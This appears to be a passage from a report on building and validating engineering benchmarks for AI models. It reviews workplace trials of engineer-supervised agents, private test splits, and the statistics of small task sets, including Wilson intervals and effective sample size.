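Before anyone uses the test to judge a model, at least three practicing engineers who didn't write the tasks should attempt a sample of them with the same files and software the model gets. Their results show how long each task takes and whether the instructions are clear. If experienced engineers do no better than new graduates, the task probably doesn't measure what engineers learn on the job. If the engineers disagree about the right answer, the grader should accept every answer they can defend.

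To test whether a higher score leads to better work when an engineer supervises the model, a company could randomly assign several models with clearly different scores to real jobs. The engineers would record all their time, including checking and corrections, and a colleague who doesn't know which model helped would assess the result. With only five or six models, such a trial can detect only a strong relationship between scores and results.

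The broadest evidence comes from outside engineering. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers each worked with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%, with smaller gains on work that involved tools. The experiment didn't test whether benchmark scores predict these gains.

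*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) reports a less encouraging trial at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots. Four engineers worked on six types of task with and without an agent, over two days eight weeks apart. One engineer missed the second day. They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. Their team lead, who knew which solutions were agent-assisted, also gave those solutions lower marks on average for whether they worked.

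The agent did worst on the three task types most similar to problems a language model had solved in the researchers' earlier tests. Fares and Herbold suggest that success on small, separate changes may not carry over to a larger job that combines them. The engineers' inexperience with agents also affected the results. They used the agent even to add or remove a comma, and it often responded by rewriting large parts of the program. Because customer data had to stay on the company's own server, the agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b, and a stronger model might have done better.

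Pradas-Gómez and colleagues got a better result at GKN Aerospace, which makes parts for jet engines. Two engineers supervised an agent that prepared load data for a strength calculation. The new data came in a different file format, in imperial units and with different names for some points, and one set of forces needed a correction factor of 1.04. The agent handled all four changes for both engineers and in ten more runs.

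Ten successes on a single task establish only the 74% reliability calculated above, and the trial didn't measure whether the agent saved time. The trial also shows why a grader should be tested on flawed examples. A language model and an expert agreed on all ten runs, but every run was correct, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model would have noticed a wrong one.

Other pilots relied on opinions or very few measurements. In *Generation and Verification* (2026), nine engineers at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO used an assistant for two weeks and rated it 3.89 out of 5, although four of them rarely used it. Satisfaction is weak evidence of better work, since the AKE engineers' desire to use AI averaged 4.33 out of 5 after the second day, despite their results. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (2026) reports shorter task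 times with an assistant that finds procedures and screens, but its time estimate comes from only nine measurements.

Supervision can also make the engineer less careful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a study in which people who checked project requirements with a language model's help found fewer faults than those without it, and saved no time. A test of the model alone would miss this effect, so a workplace trial should measure what the engineer and the model achieve together. None of these pilots compared several models with known test scores, so it is still unclear how well engineering tests predict supervised work.

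Finally, the company should keep part of the test private to limit leaks into training data. People who rewrite prompts until the score rises may be fitting them to particular tasks, so they shouldn't see the private tasks or results while they do this. The private part needs the same mix of topics and forms as the rest, or a gap between the two scores will be hard to interpret. New numbers are enough to refresh the shorter forms, but the full schedule needs new project files. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend rerunning tests whenever the model, prompt, tools or documents change.

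### Few realistic tasks or many short questions

People disagree about where to spend a limited budget. Those who favor realistic tasks point out that even a large set of short questions leaves out most of the job. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that most benchmarks have covered fairly narrow tasks, while jobs are messier and more open-ended.

The case for short questions is also strong. Epoch AI finds that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, so a cheap test can tell us a lot about a model's general ability. Carefully written short questions can also stay useful for years. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* gives the example of GPQA, which models took about two years to saturate, but its questions were expensive because several experts reviewed each one.

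Realistic sets are usually small. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists 66 tasks for one test of work at the command line and 240 for its own test of professional work, compared with 12,032 questions for MMLU-Pro. A set of 1,749 legal tasks shows that larger ones are possible. These are the 95% ranges for a score on 85 tasks, the size of Google's test, and on 2,000 questions, if each answer is simply right or wrong:

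| Score | 85 tasks | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 48% to 52% |
| 80% | 70% to 87% | 78% to 82% |
| 95% | 88% to 98% | 94% to 96% |

The ranges use the Wilson method, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend for small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The usual formula, a score plus or minus about two standard errors, often gives ranges that are too narrow. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a perfect score on a very small test a margin of zero.

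Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many tasks, or 340 instead of 85. Google's project paid engineers an average of $4,663 for each task they wrote from start to finish, so 340 tasks would cost almost $1.6 million at that rate.

The precision of the short questions can also be misleading. Suppose a company makes its 2,000 questions from 100 templates with 20 sets of numbers each, so the questions aren't independent. If ρ is the correlation between results on two versions of the same template, and m is the number of versions, the effective number of questions is

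n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.5, the 2,000 questions give about as much information as 190 independent ones, and the margin of error at a score of 80% grows from 1.8 percentage points to 5.7. To cover a field well, a company needs more templates rather than more versions of each template.

Even a test of 2,000 independent short questions can be precise without measuring how well a model does industrial tasks. Suppose a model could do 55% of a company's cable schedules acceptably. If it scored 85% on the short questions, the margin of error would be under 2 points, but the score would be a poor guide to its performance on the schedules. If it scored 50% on 85 realistic schedules, the margin would be more than 10 points, but the range would include the true figure of 55%.

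A mixed set provides both kinds of information as long as the company reports the scores separately. If it combined 2,000 short questions and 85 realistic tasks into one percentage, the realistic tasks would make up about 4% of the total, and a model whose score on them fell from 50% to zero would lose only about 2 points overall.

For low-voltage distribution, the company could report three scores, each with its own margin of error: one for the short questions, broken down by topic, one for choosing the smallest cable, and one for full schedules. There are enough short questions to show that a model is weak on, say, motor starting. The schedules can show that a model that calculates very well is working from outdated drawings. Because there are so few schedules, the company should treat a 5-point difference between two models on them as a tie and choose by cost or by a supervised trial on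 its own projects.
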